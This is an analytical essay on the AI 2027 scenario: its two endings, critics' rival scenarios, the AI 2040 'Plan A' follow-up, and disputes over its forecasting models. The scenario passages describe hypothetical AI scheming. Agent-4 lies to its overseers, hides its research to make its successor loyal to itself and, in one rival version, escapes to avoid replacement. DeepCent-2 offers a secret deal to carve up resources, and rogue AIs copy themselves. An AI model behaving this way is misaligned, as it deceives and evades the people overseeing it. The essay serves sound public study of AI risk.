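Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a broader objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He thinks the scenario implicitly assumes that the leading AI quickly gains "godlike economic and destructive powers". In the race ending, the same technology cures most diseases but doesn't give people better defences against an engineered plague or a hostile AI. One possible answer is that by 2029 the AIs run the laboratories and factories, so nobody has trustworthy help building defences. That works only if no other company has a strong AI of its own, and the race ending hardly mentions OpenBrain's American rivals after the vote.

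### The slowdown ending

Before shutting Agent-4 down, the committee locks the shared memory that its copies use to communicate. The copies then have to message one another in English on Slack, where weaker AIs can read everything. Agent-4 has already told many lies, and its copies can't coordinate well enough to keep those lies consistent. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times as much alignment expertise.

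The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask them all the same questions about their research. Every version replies that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. When the researchers press for details, the versions contradict one another. It turns out that Agent-4 has mostly learned how to interpret the inside of a neural network, and was hiding this so that it could make the next AI loyal to itself. OpenBrain finally shuts it down and builds a new series of models:

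| Model | Date | Can people follow its reasoning? | Is it aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | Yes | No |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Not directly, but Safer-2 can | The safety case is good enough for the researchers |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No | The tests look good, but AIs wrote most of them |

Safer-1 speeds up algorithmic progress 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it in much the same way. But it reasons in English, so people would notice any serious plotting. The AI Futures Project has the researchers try many training methods and read the model's thoughts each time to see which rules it has really adopted. That leads to Safer-2, and from then on each model helps to check the next. (The main text has OpenBrain shut Agent-4 down before it builds Safer-1. In a footnote, though,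 the company uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because people can't keep up without it.)

In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to merge most of the compute of five rival American companies into OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders cooperate because they get a place in the new organisation. Some of the people now in charge fantasise about taking over the world, which they could do by training the AIs to be secretly loyal to them. Nobody tries, because some have scruples, others fear betrayal by their allies or the AIs, and an AI that thinks in readable English can't easily hide a secret loyalty. The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, and every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the AI.

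The slowdown doesn't last long. In February Safer-3 describes three options: hold back and let China win, race, or make a deal. The President chooses to race. In April some people beg for more time before building superintelligence, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain goes ahead. Safer-4 arrives just four months later than superintelligence does in the race ending.

DeepCent-2 is misaligned, and in July it secretly offers Safer-4 a bargain. Safer-4 would get most of the resources in space and a nearly free hand on Earth, DeepCent-2 would get the rest, and a public peace treaty would hide the arrangement from Beijing. Safer-4 reports the offer to the White House. Both countries then switch to Consensus-1, as in the race ending, but this time one of the AIs that designed it is on the side of its humans. The Vice President wins the election in November, poverty disappears over the next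 few years, and in 2030 rockets leave to settle the solar system.

The Oversight Committee still controls the AIs, and the AI Futures Project leaves open what the committee does with them. One member might warn Congress about a plot by the others, and control might then spread to Congress and eventually to the public. Or the members might keep their power, because they like it or because they're afraid of what a superintelligent investigator would find in their pasts. The authors think both are plausible. In a footnote, they use C. S. Lewis's word "Conditioners", from *The Abolition of Man*, for those who can shape all later generations as they please. The Conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending, and the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

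### The authors don't consider the endings equally likely

The team wrote the race ending first. The AI Futures Project said at launch that they did this by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", without trying to reach any particular result. Then they returned to the vote and asked how humans would be most likely to stay in control from there. That question assumes humans do stay in control, so the team could write the second ending without expecting it to happen.

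The slowdown ending also depends more on luck. In a footnote, the authors say that OpenBrain could very plausibly have failed to catch Agent-4 scheming. The race ending would hardly change without that discovery, because the committee votes to continue despite the evidence, but the slowdown ending couldn't happen. The AI Futures Project admits that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, and calls it a best guess at how we could "successfully muddle through" with luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles.

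Kokotajlo has since been much blunter about those assumptions. In the scenario, OpenBrain has an aligned model three months after the vote and a superintelligence after six. Luisa Rodriguez asked him in an interview why a month or two wouldn't be enough to fix the problems on the way to superintelligence (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). "You think you can do all this in three months?" he replied, and guessed it would probably take more than a year. He also thinks that, under current conditions, AIs are more likely than not to turn on us. The published scenario doesn't give a probability for either ending, and it would have been clearer if it had.

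The authors warn in a box just before the vote, and again in one at the end, that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They add in the second box that Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless seem to be aiming for something like it. They qualify this in a footnote, saying that most people at the leading companies are arguably aiming for something more like the race ending, but expect it to go well because they don't think the AIs will be misaligned.

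### What a choice of two hides

If AI 2027 had ended only in extinction, many readers might have concluded that nothing could be done. With two endings, they can see that two changed votes would have prevented the disaster. The vote also gives people who disagree about AI policy a specific decision to argue about.

But the endings differ both in what the committee decides and in whether OpenBrain ends up with an aligned AI. Those are separate questions, so there are four combinations, and AI 2027 tells the story of two:

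| | The AI is misaligned | The AI is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain keeps going | Race ending | No ending, though many people at AI companies expect this |
| OpenBrain slows down | No ending, though the alignment team worries about it | Slowdown ending |

Someone who reads only the two endings could easily conclude that racing leads to extinction and slowing down leads to safety. Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned in September, which rules out an ending where the committee races and humanity survives. But the committee could still slow down for a few months and everyone could die anyway, since the alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, nobody will find out until it's too late. Including that as a third ending would probably have done more than the two boxes do to discourage readers from treating the slowdown as a plan.

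Even with a third ending, OpenBrain would reach superintelligence within about six months of the vote. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that progress would slow without anyone deciding to stop it, because start-ups would turn into ordinary corporate suppliers, companies would spend more of their compute on serving customers, and society would push back. The AI Futures Project agreed that these effects are real, but replied that the intelligence explosion takes only about a year and happens mostly in private. Leicht had expected that reply and argued that investors and governments wouldn't keep increasing their support without successful products. The project thinks private demonstrations would be enough, and pointed out that Safe Superintelligence was worth $30 billion without having made a product. That is a good answer if the takeoff lasts one year, but a much less convincing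 one if it lasts five.

Despite the authors' warnings, people still reduce the scenario to two outcomes. Rodriguez and Cox say it ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, one of the authors, calls the two outcomes "oligarchy or extinction". Both summaries leave out that the committee might give up its power, which the slowdown ending treats as a real possibility.

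### The prizes and the rival scenarios

The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 prizes, hoping other people would write the missing branches. On its website, it listed *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of the Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* as earlier scenarios that would have met the standard. It also linked to an alternative branch by David Abecassis, who had commented on early drafts. The early entries mostly disappointed Kokotajlo, and there doesn't seem to be a public list of winners. The prizes may have encouraged some people to write, but the better-known rival scenarios came from people who already had something to say.

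Within weeks of the launch, a writer called Yitzi published *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth of compute, which delays the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project replied that this could happen. If each shock had a 30% chance, it said, none would be likely enough to include in the story, but at least one would probably happen. If the three shocks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 66% (1 − 0.7³), and the chance of all three would be under 3% (0.3³). But a war over Taiwan could easily cause a crash, so the combination in Yitzi's version is more likely than that. The AI Futures Project also conceded that some kind of interruption is more likely than the smooth path in AI 2027.

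Alvin Ånestrand expected a "more chaotic" future. His *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) departs from AI 2027 in mid-2026, when AIs begin copying themselves across the internet outside anyone's control. It has its own forecasts, including one for the number of rogue AIs. At first these AIs are too dumb to be a serious danger. In *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, Ånestrand explains the larger change, which comes in October 2027. Agent-4 discovers that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer model, and escapes.

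Ånestrand's version replaces one of the weakest scenes in AI 2027, in which Agent-4 lets the committee cut off its shared memory. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered an escape but decided that Agent-4 would lose more than it gained, because people would eventually notice, and it could expect to design its own successor if it stayed. Kokotajlo also called escaping while the humans were still collecting evidence "a super risky strategy". That makes sense as long as Agent-4 has a future at OpenBrain. Once the committee has decided to slow down, Agent-4 has much less to lose, and Ånestrand's version seems at least as plausible.

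Other groups used different formats. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios together in *Advanced AI possible futures*, ranging from a plateau to a rapid takeoff. CFG built them by combining the main uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and who controls it, in different ways. Outside experts commented on the drafts, and CFG had informal contact with existing scenario projects, including AI 2027. In the plateau scenario, businesses find that AI needs a lot of customisation, security reviews and staff training, so the benefits come slowly and private investors stop funding huge training facilities. Investors have not stopped since, but CFG didn't predict that they would. Readers of all five scenarios are unlikely to mistake any one of them for a prediction, but nobody can score CFG's accuracy, because it didn't choose one scenario as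 its forecast.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, looked for good outcomes in *Two new AI futures mapped out*, which introduces two detailed paths to 2035. In one, companies concentrate on AI tools that assist people and don't act on their own. The other is about "d/acc", Buterin's idea of speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves and keep power decentralised. The institute doesn't predict or endorse either path, but the forecasting site Metaculus published questions about the milestones, so readers can estimate how likely the steps are.

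### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own account of a good future, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The group calls it "Plan A" to make clear that it is a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

The story starts in a world much like that of AI 2027. In the 2028 presidential election, the candidates argue over several plans. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists them as a verified slowdown agreed with China (Plan A), sabotaging China (Plan B), using some of America's lead to work on safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and stopping indefinitely (Plan S).

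Under Plan A, the two countries control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. A government would need more than a decade to secretly train a dangerous AI on the remaining 1.5%, which is one reason the plan doesn't last much longer than that. AI companies keep improving their models under a shared limit, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. Billions of these AIs then work on alignment inside data centres they can't escape. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and a national dividend supports everyone else. Around 2040, people trust the AIs enough to give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while humans continue to decide ordinary policy.

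Plan A is close to the opposite of the slowdown ending. In AI 2027 the President gives one company half of the world's AI compute, whereas Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a monopoly on AI would be terrible and that other companies and countries should be able to catch up. OpenBrain does its research in secret, but companies under Plan A publish nearly everything about theirs. Readers who took the slowdown ending as advice misunderstood what the authors wanted, but a detailed correction came only 15 months later.

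The two works tell their stories in similar ways, but use some of the devices differently:

| Device | AI 2027 | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To predict | To recommend |
| Calendar | Mostly monthly in 2027, then yearly in the race ending | Yearly, from 2027 to 2040 |
| Choice | One vote, with both results told in full | Five plans, with one told in full |
| American government | Does what the authors expect | Makes only good decisions |
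| China | Does what the authors expect | Does what the authors expect, including cheating when it pays |
| Supporting detail | Boxes, footnotes and research papers | More than a dozen supplements |

Alexander, who contributed less writing this time and isn't listed as an author, told readers of Astral Codex Ten that America is wise in Plan A "by narrative fiat". In 2021 Kokotajlo had criticised authors who choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. Plan A openly does this for America, but it also predicts how everyone else would react, so it is partly a forecast. If it is wrong about China's reaction, for example, the plan fails even with a perfect American president.

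The year in the title is again less precise than it looks. Alexander says superintelligence follows soon after the 2040 handover only for "narrative flow". He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long. The authors also moved their ideas about dividing up galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that policymakers would find them weird. AI 2027, by contrast, put the settlement of space in the main text of both endings.

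Some readers found the premise too generous. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten called the scenario a work of fantasy because an America that makes only good decisions is so unlikely that smaller problems hardly matter. Another, in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, had never understood who such scenarios were for and suspected that much of this one was too "out there" to persuade people. Paul Roetzer of SmarterX, an AI education company, found the early chapters entirely believable but doubted that Plan A was the viable one of the five options.

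Kokotajlo told Axios that it's still good to recommend the right thing to people who probably won't listen. Alexander says the plan sets a minimum standard, so voters can ask whether a politician with a different proposal knows where it leads and whether the outcome would be as good. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks the risk of total catastrophe would be roughly 15% even then. Together, these estimates give a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

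Tóth Csaba made a more specific objection in a comment under the launch post by Kokotajlo and colleagues. He praised the plan's detail but thought it assumed that political leaders would adopt the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028. He was also surprised that the government never simply takes over the AI companies. He argued that the public dislikes them, the Defense Production Act already exists, and a candidate could easily outdo rivals by promising a takeover. He doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the President does use the Defense Production Act to take the first step.

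## Do the technical supplements support the story's pace?

The story's dates are older than most of the modelling published to support them. When work began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, and Lifland told Filan that this rested largely on intuition. AIs already seemed very good at most things except long tasks, which require them to plan, notice their mistakes and recover. Developers had barely begun to train them for such tasks. Kokotajlo also expected AIs to max out every benchmark he could think of by the end of 2027.

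Dean finished most of the compute forecast early, and the team copied its numbers into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when the story's dates were already hard to change. Lifland said the takeoff work helped the team space out the milestones, but that otherwise the two forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The team can't have originally got 2027 from the main data in the timelines forecast, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published them in early 2025, after the team had written its December 2024 draft.

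The people who made the models already knew the story's dates, and the models are a check on those dates. They can still be good evidence even though they came later. Lifland says the modelling changed his own mind, moving his median for AGI from the mid-2030s to about 2031.

### Extending METR's trend

METR gave AI models software tasks and timed skilled people on the same tasks. An AI with an 80% *time horizon* of 15 minutes succeeds, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025, had that time horizon. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster rate was based on few data points. AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

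To get a date from the trend, Lifland and Jurkovic had to decide what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose about a month and a half of work. Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real projects, but set the longer horizon because METR's tests give clearer feedback, which makes them easier than real work. The people METR timed also weren't the very best and didn't know the code. On problems in METR's own software, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times longer.

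Starting from 15 minutes, Jurkovic's threshold is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16 (a work year is 2,000 hours). They set the current doubling time at 4.5 months, between METR's two figures. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every later doubling would take just as long, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's weights were nearly the same. With their median inputs, these are the times to reach each threshold:

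| Time per doubling | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Always 7 months, METR's long-run trend | 5.8 years | 9.5 years |
| Always 4.5 months | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| 4.5 months, then 10% less each time | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |

The superhuman coder in AI 2027 arrives just under two years after publication, sooner than any of these. The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AIs than the ones they sell. The largest adjustment assumes that progress speeds up as AIs begin to help with research. With these adjustments, both forecasters' median arrival dates for the superhuman coder were in 2027.

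### From test tasks to real work

Lifland put more weight on another method, which estimates the differences between tests and real work one at a time. It begins when AIs match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research engineering. Lifland and Jurkovic then list the remaining gaps and how many months each would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates:

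| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland's median | FutureSearch's median |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions, with no ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| The exact work AI companies do | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Running many copies at 30 times human speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

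There was little data for most of these gaps, and the write-up openly presents the estimates as rough. For work without ready-made tests, Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges, using the AI model o3-mini for the calculation, and kept the result because it seemed roughly right. FutureSearch thought closing the same gap would take three times as long.

Although the forecasters accepted the same list of gaps, this method gave medians of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's forecasters explain in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that they then added about a year because governments might intervene and AI companies might stumble or have other priorities.

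A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* doubted the whole approach, arguing that people are bad at guessing which skills a job needs and discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from superhuman coding, but that the warning was worth remembering. The model accounts for this problem only in the last row of the table, where Lifland allows less time for all unforeseen gaps than for making the AI faster and cheaper.

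### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Because the takeoff forecast starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027, it offers no support for that date. For each later milestone, the AI Futures Project estimates how long people would need to reach it with no help from AI and no extra compute. A simulation then shortens that time using the progress multiplier, which rises along the way. These are the medians:

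| Step | Humans alone | Multiplier, start to end | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| To artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Adding these steps to March 2027 gives July, November and December, close to the story's August, November and December. But the model's median for superintelligence is April 2028, four months after the story's date. Adding up medians gives too early a date here because each step could finish only a few months early but could run decades late. Lifland told Filan about the same effect in a newer forecast. His median dates for two milestones were three years apart, although his median for the time between them was 1.25 years.

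The estimates of how long humans alone would take are the weakest part. To get the 19 years, the AI Futures Project assumes that ten years of research produce an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and that five more, which increase total research by a factor of 1.5, produce one as good as its best. The step from best to superintelligent is by definition twice as big as the step from median to best, so total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If the step from median to best had taken ten years instead of five, the same calculation would add 60 years.

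The 80% interval for the final step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Lifland told Filan that the method's biggest weakness was that it's hard to know how to ask anyone about these numbers.

The multipliers come from small surveys and guesswork. For the superhuman AI researcher, multiplying a list of guessed speedups gave 417, which the authors thought was too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. They called the agreement surprising, but it is less so because both methods include the same factor of 2.5. The authors got that factor by asking eight friends, who work or used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people.

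The forecast leaves out any growth in compute, which makes it more cautious. But it also leaves out a delay that the team has since added to its newer model. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), companies have to train a model before they benefit from better software, and accounting for this delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### The curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast and its code. Its main target was the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

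Suppose the first doubling takes a time T. The next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10T. With T at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029:

| Doublings | Time horizon | Length of latest doubling | Months since the start |
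|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | – | 0 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 3 months | 18 |
| 10 | 1.6 work months | 1.7 months | 29 |
| 16 | 8 work years | 4 weeks | 37 |
| 30 | 134,000 work years | 6 days | 43 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 0 | 45 |

The horizon after t months is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58. Beyond month 45 the bracket is negative and the result is a complex number, which, as titotal pointed out, is what the curve predicts for 2030. The simulation never gets that far because it stops at the threshold for a superhuman coder, but titotal wanted a good reason for choosing such an odd curve.

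The date when the time horizon becomes infinite depends only on T and the 10%. An AI that started with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds would also reach an infinite one in 45 months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) answer in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In their theory, doublings get easier because the AIs are more capable, so a much weaker AI should take much longer to achieve each one. If the curve started at one millisecond, its first doubling would take about three years.

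This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but the forecast still depends heavily on two numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic gave T a range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts infinity 25 to 90 months away. They gave no range for the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks, and Lifland told Filan that they chose it because it "seems roughly reasonable". If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the limit would be 20T, or seven and a half years when T is 4.5 months.

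### Should doublings get faster?

The original write-up cited the recent speedup in METR's data. METR had warned that the speedup might be a one-off gain from starting to train AIs as agents, and Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that it isn't strong evidence.

Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that progress was speeding up because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But titotal showed that this shorter delay implies slower progress. If older models were held longer before release, the progress from them to newer models took longer than the release dates suggest. Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew the argument.

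Their remaining argument is that short tasks mostly need specialised knowledge, while long ones mostly need planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. titotal suspected the reverse for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

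Lifland and Kokotajlo also argue that an AI much better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, since it wouldn't start to fail at any length. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the time horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

This is a fairly good argument about where the curve ends up, but it doesn't show that doublings were already speeding up in 2025. Lifland himself suspects the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months, and he thinks the curve is too aggressive for shorter ones. If each doubling kept taking 4.5 months, AIs wouldn't be able to do week-long tasks until about January 2028, unless AI sped up the research.

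Lifland has nevertheless become more confident in the general idea of faster-than-exponential growth. He told Filan that he now gives it a weight of about 90%, twice what he gave it in the model titotal criticised.

### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. For 2022 it gave a progress multiplier of about 0.6, as if AI tools had made research slower than having none. The faster-than-exponential curve also missed METR's older measurements.

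Lifland and Kokotajlo traced much of this to a bug. AI's multiplier on the pace of research was meant to rise from 1.1 to 8.5 by the time of the superhuman coder, with the part above 1 growing at a steady percentage rate. Halfway there, the multiplier should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. The code instead applied the steady growth to the whole multiplier, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Fixing the bug made the median forecast for the superhuman coder's arrival nine months later.

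With the bug fixed, the faster-than-exponential curve fits past data much better, and the exponential curve fits the earliest measurements worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that the good fit was partly luck, because they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it.

The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, with a guessed maximum, and predicts that AIs will match the best humans in 2026. But the simulation doesn't use that result. It uses dates the forecasters entered themselves, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that the write-up did include those dates (titotal at first said otherwise, then retracted it) and that adjusting a trend by judgement is reasonable. They accept that the RE-Bench section had little point, which they blame on a lack of time, and they dropped it from their next model.

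titotal's most serious objection has nothing to do with bugs. METR had only 11 data points, and many different curves fit them. titotal drew two that were almost impossible to tell apart on the past data, each with three adjustable numbers. By 2030 one predicts an infinite time horizon and the other predicts a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog. But it means the data can't choose between the story's pace and a much slower one, so the forecasters' judgement has to.

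### How far the corrections moved the dates

Lifland had begun revising the model before titotal's critique appeared, prompted by comments from a reader called Peter Johnson. The update, dated 7 May 2025, mainly corrected how the model handled diminishing returns. The original version assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast, even though later discoveries are usually harder. These are Lifland and Jurkovic's figures for Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder:

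| Method | April 2025 | May 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the time-horizon trend | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Estimating the gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 |

Fixing the bug titotal had found moved the first of these dates again, to November 2029. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. The team has revised its dates several times since.

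Lifland and Kokotajlo say such corrections are normal in a young field. They mention an earlier takeoff model by Tom Davidson, which inspired much of theirs. Correcting one error in that model would move its median from around 2040 to around 2030. The example is fair, and it shows that mistakes can also make forecasts too late. But if one correction can move a forecast by a decade, models of this kind are far too imprecise to support a date in a particular month.

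A 30% chance is still a lot for an event this important, so the claim that a superhuman coder could plausibly arrive by the end of 2027 holds after the corrections. The speed of the takeoff is harder to assess, because titotal didn't examine that forecast and its inputs are even less certain.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal has no objection to rough models as an exercise, but doesn't want people to base life decisions on them, and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that people can't avoid making some assumption about when AGI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays a high cost now for benefits spread over a whole career. Going without thinking about AGI amounts to assuming that it's far away. They argue that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", and they challenge critics to produce something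 better.

They are right that an explicit model is easier to correct than an intuition. titotal could find the bug because the code was public. But readers also need to know how much of the model is intuition. The version posted in April 2025 as *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* opens with medians and intervals, with no general warning beside them. In December the team added a notice to both forecasts saying they rely "substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland and Kokotajlo say they never claimed the certainty of physics, but accept they could have communicated this better.

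### The graph that didn't come from the model

A box in AI 2027 explained why the team expected a superhuman coder in early 2027 and showed a graph of METR's measurements with a smooth curve rising to that date. The team also shared versions of the graph on social media. When new models landed near the curve, Alexander wrote that they seemed to support one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo said the data were consistent with the forecast, but that it was "way too early to call".

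titotal noticed that the curve didn't match the model. Lifland had drawn a simplified one in which each doubling was supposed to take 15% less time than the last, where the model used 10%. He had meant to replace it with a real result from the simulation, but Lifland and Kokotajlo say he ran out of time before the launch.

Late in 2025, the team found that even the simplified curve was wrong. The code had made each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the horizon itself. Doubling a horizon of 2⁴ seconds gives 2⁵ seconds, while doubling its logarithm gives 2⁸ seconds. The team apologised and made a revised graph showing the original curve beside real results from the model.

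Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that the mistake made their case look weaker. The wrong curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path, so new AIs had to do better to match it. They also say the new results were only minor evidence, mostly about how quickly time horizons were doubling rather than whether the doublings were getting faster.

They may be right about the direction of the error, but the graph still made the story seem more credible than the model justified. Someone who saw new results land on the curve would naturally think a research model had passed a test, but the simulation had never produced that curve.

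## Does a detailed story make its events seem more likely than they are?

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make the prediction more likely. In late 2026 in AI 2027, the US Department of Defense gives OpenBrain more work, and a footnote specifies the type of contract. In every future where the footnote comes true, the main text comes true too. But the department could also hire OpenBrain under some other contract, so the version with the footnote can't be the likelier of the two. If the department had an 80% chance of giving OpenBrain more work, and a 25% chance of then choosing that contract, the detailed version would have a 20% chance. Psychologists call this the *conjunction rule*:

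P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Every added detail, including the month of the theft and the 6–4 vote, makes the story as a whole less likely. In experiments, however, people often become more confident when the extra detail makes a better story.

### Linda and the forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, ran the best-known tests. They described a woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option.

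Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging how well each statement matched the description of Linda. "Bank teller" matches it badly, and adding that she is a feminist improves the match. When the researchers told students only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman changed the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. In a new group, 57% still rated the longer statement as more likely. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on the original wording, but 36% of them made the mistake.

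Linda is a long way from AI forecasting, but some of the other tests are closer. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The researchers also tested students on a deadly flood in North America, with and without a Californian earthquake to cause it. These are the average (geometric mean) estimates:

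| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate. The LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have read the shorter one as "suspension but no invasion".

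The conjunction rule shows that the two groups' averages can't both be right, but not which one is wrong. The invasion story may have made the second group overconfident, or the first group may have put the chance too low because they couldn't think of a way for relations to collapse. This matters for AI 2027 because Alexander rewrote it for people who couldn't picture anything between today's chatbots and superintelligence. A story can correct that failure of imagination or overcorrect it, and readers probably can't tell which has happened from how convinced they feel.

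Added details seem to mislead people more when they suggest a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. In another group, where the age and the heart attack belonged to two different men, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Motives have a similar effect. Students ranked a suspect as more likely to have killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than to have killed an employee at all.

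AI 2027 is full of causes and motives. For example, OpenBrain hands its security to Agent-4 because it fears another theft. Tversky and Kahneman warned about such scenarios, comparing a forecaster who adds plausible causes to a lawyer who guesses at a motive. The guess makes the lawyer's case more coherent but, if anything, less likely to be true.

### How far can these results be trusted?

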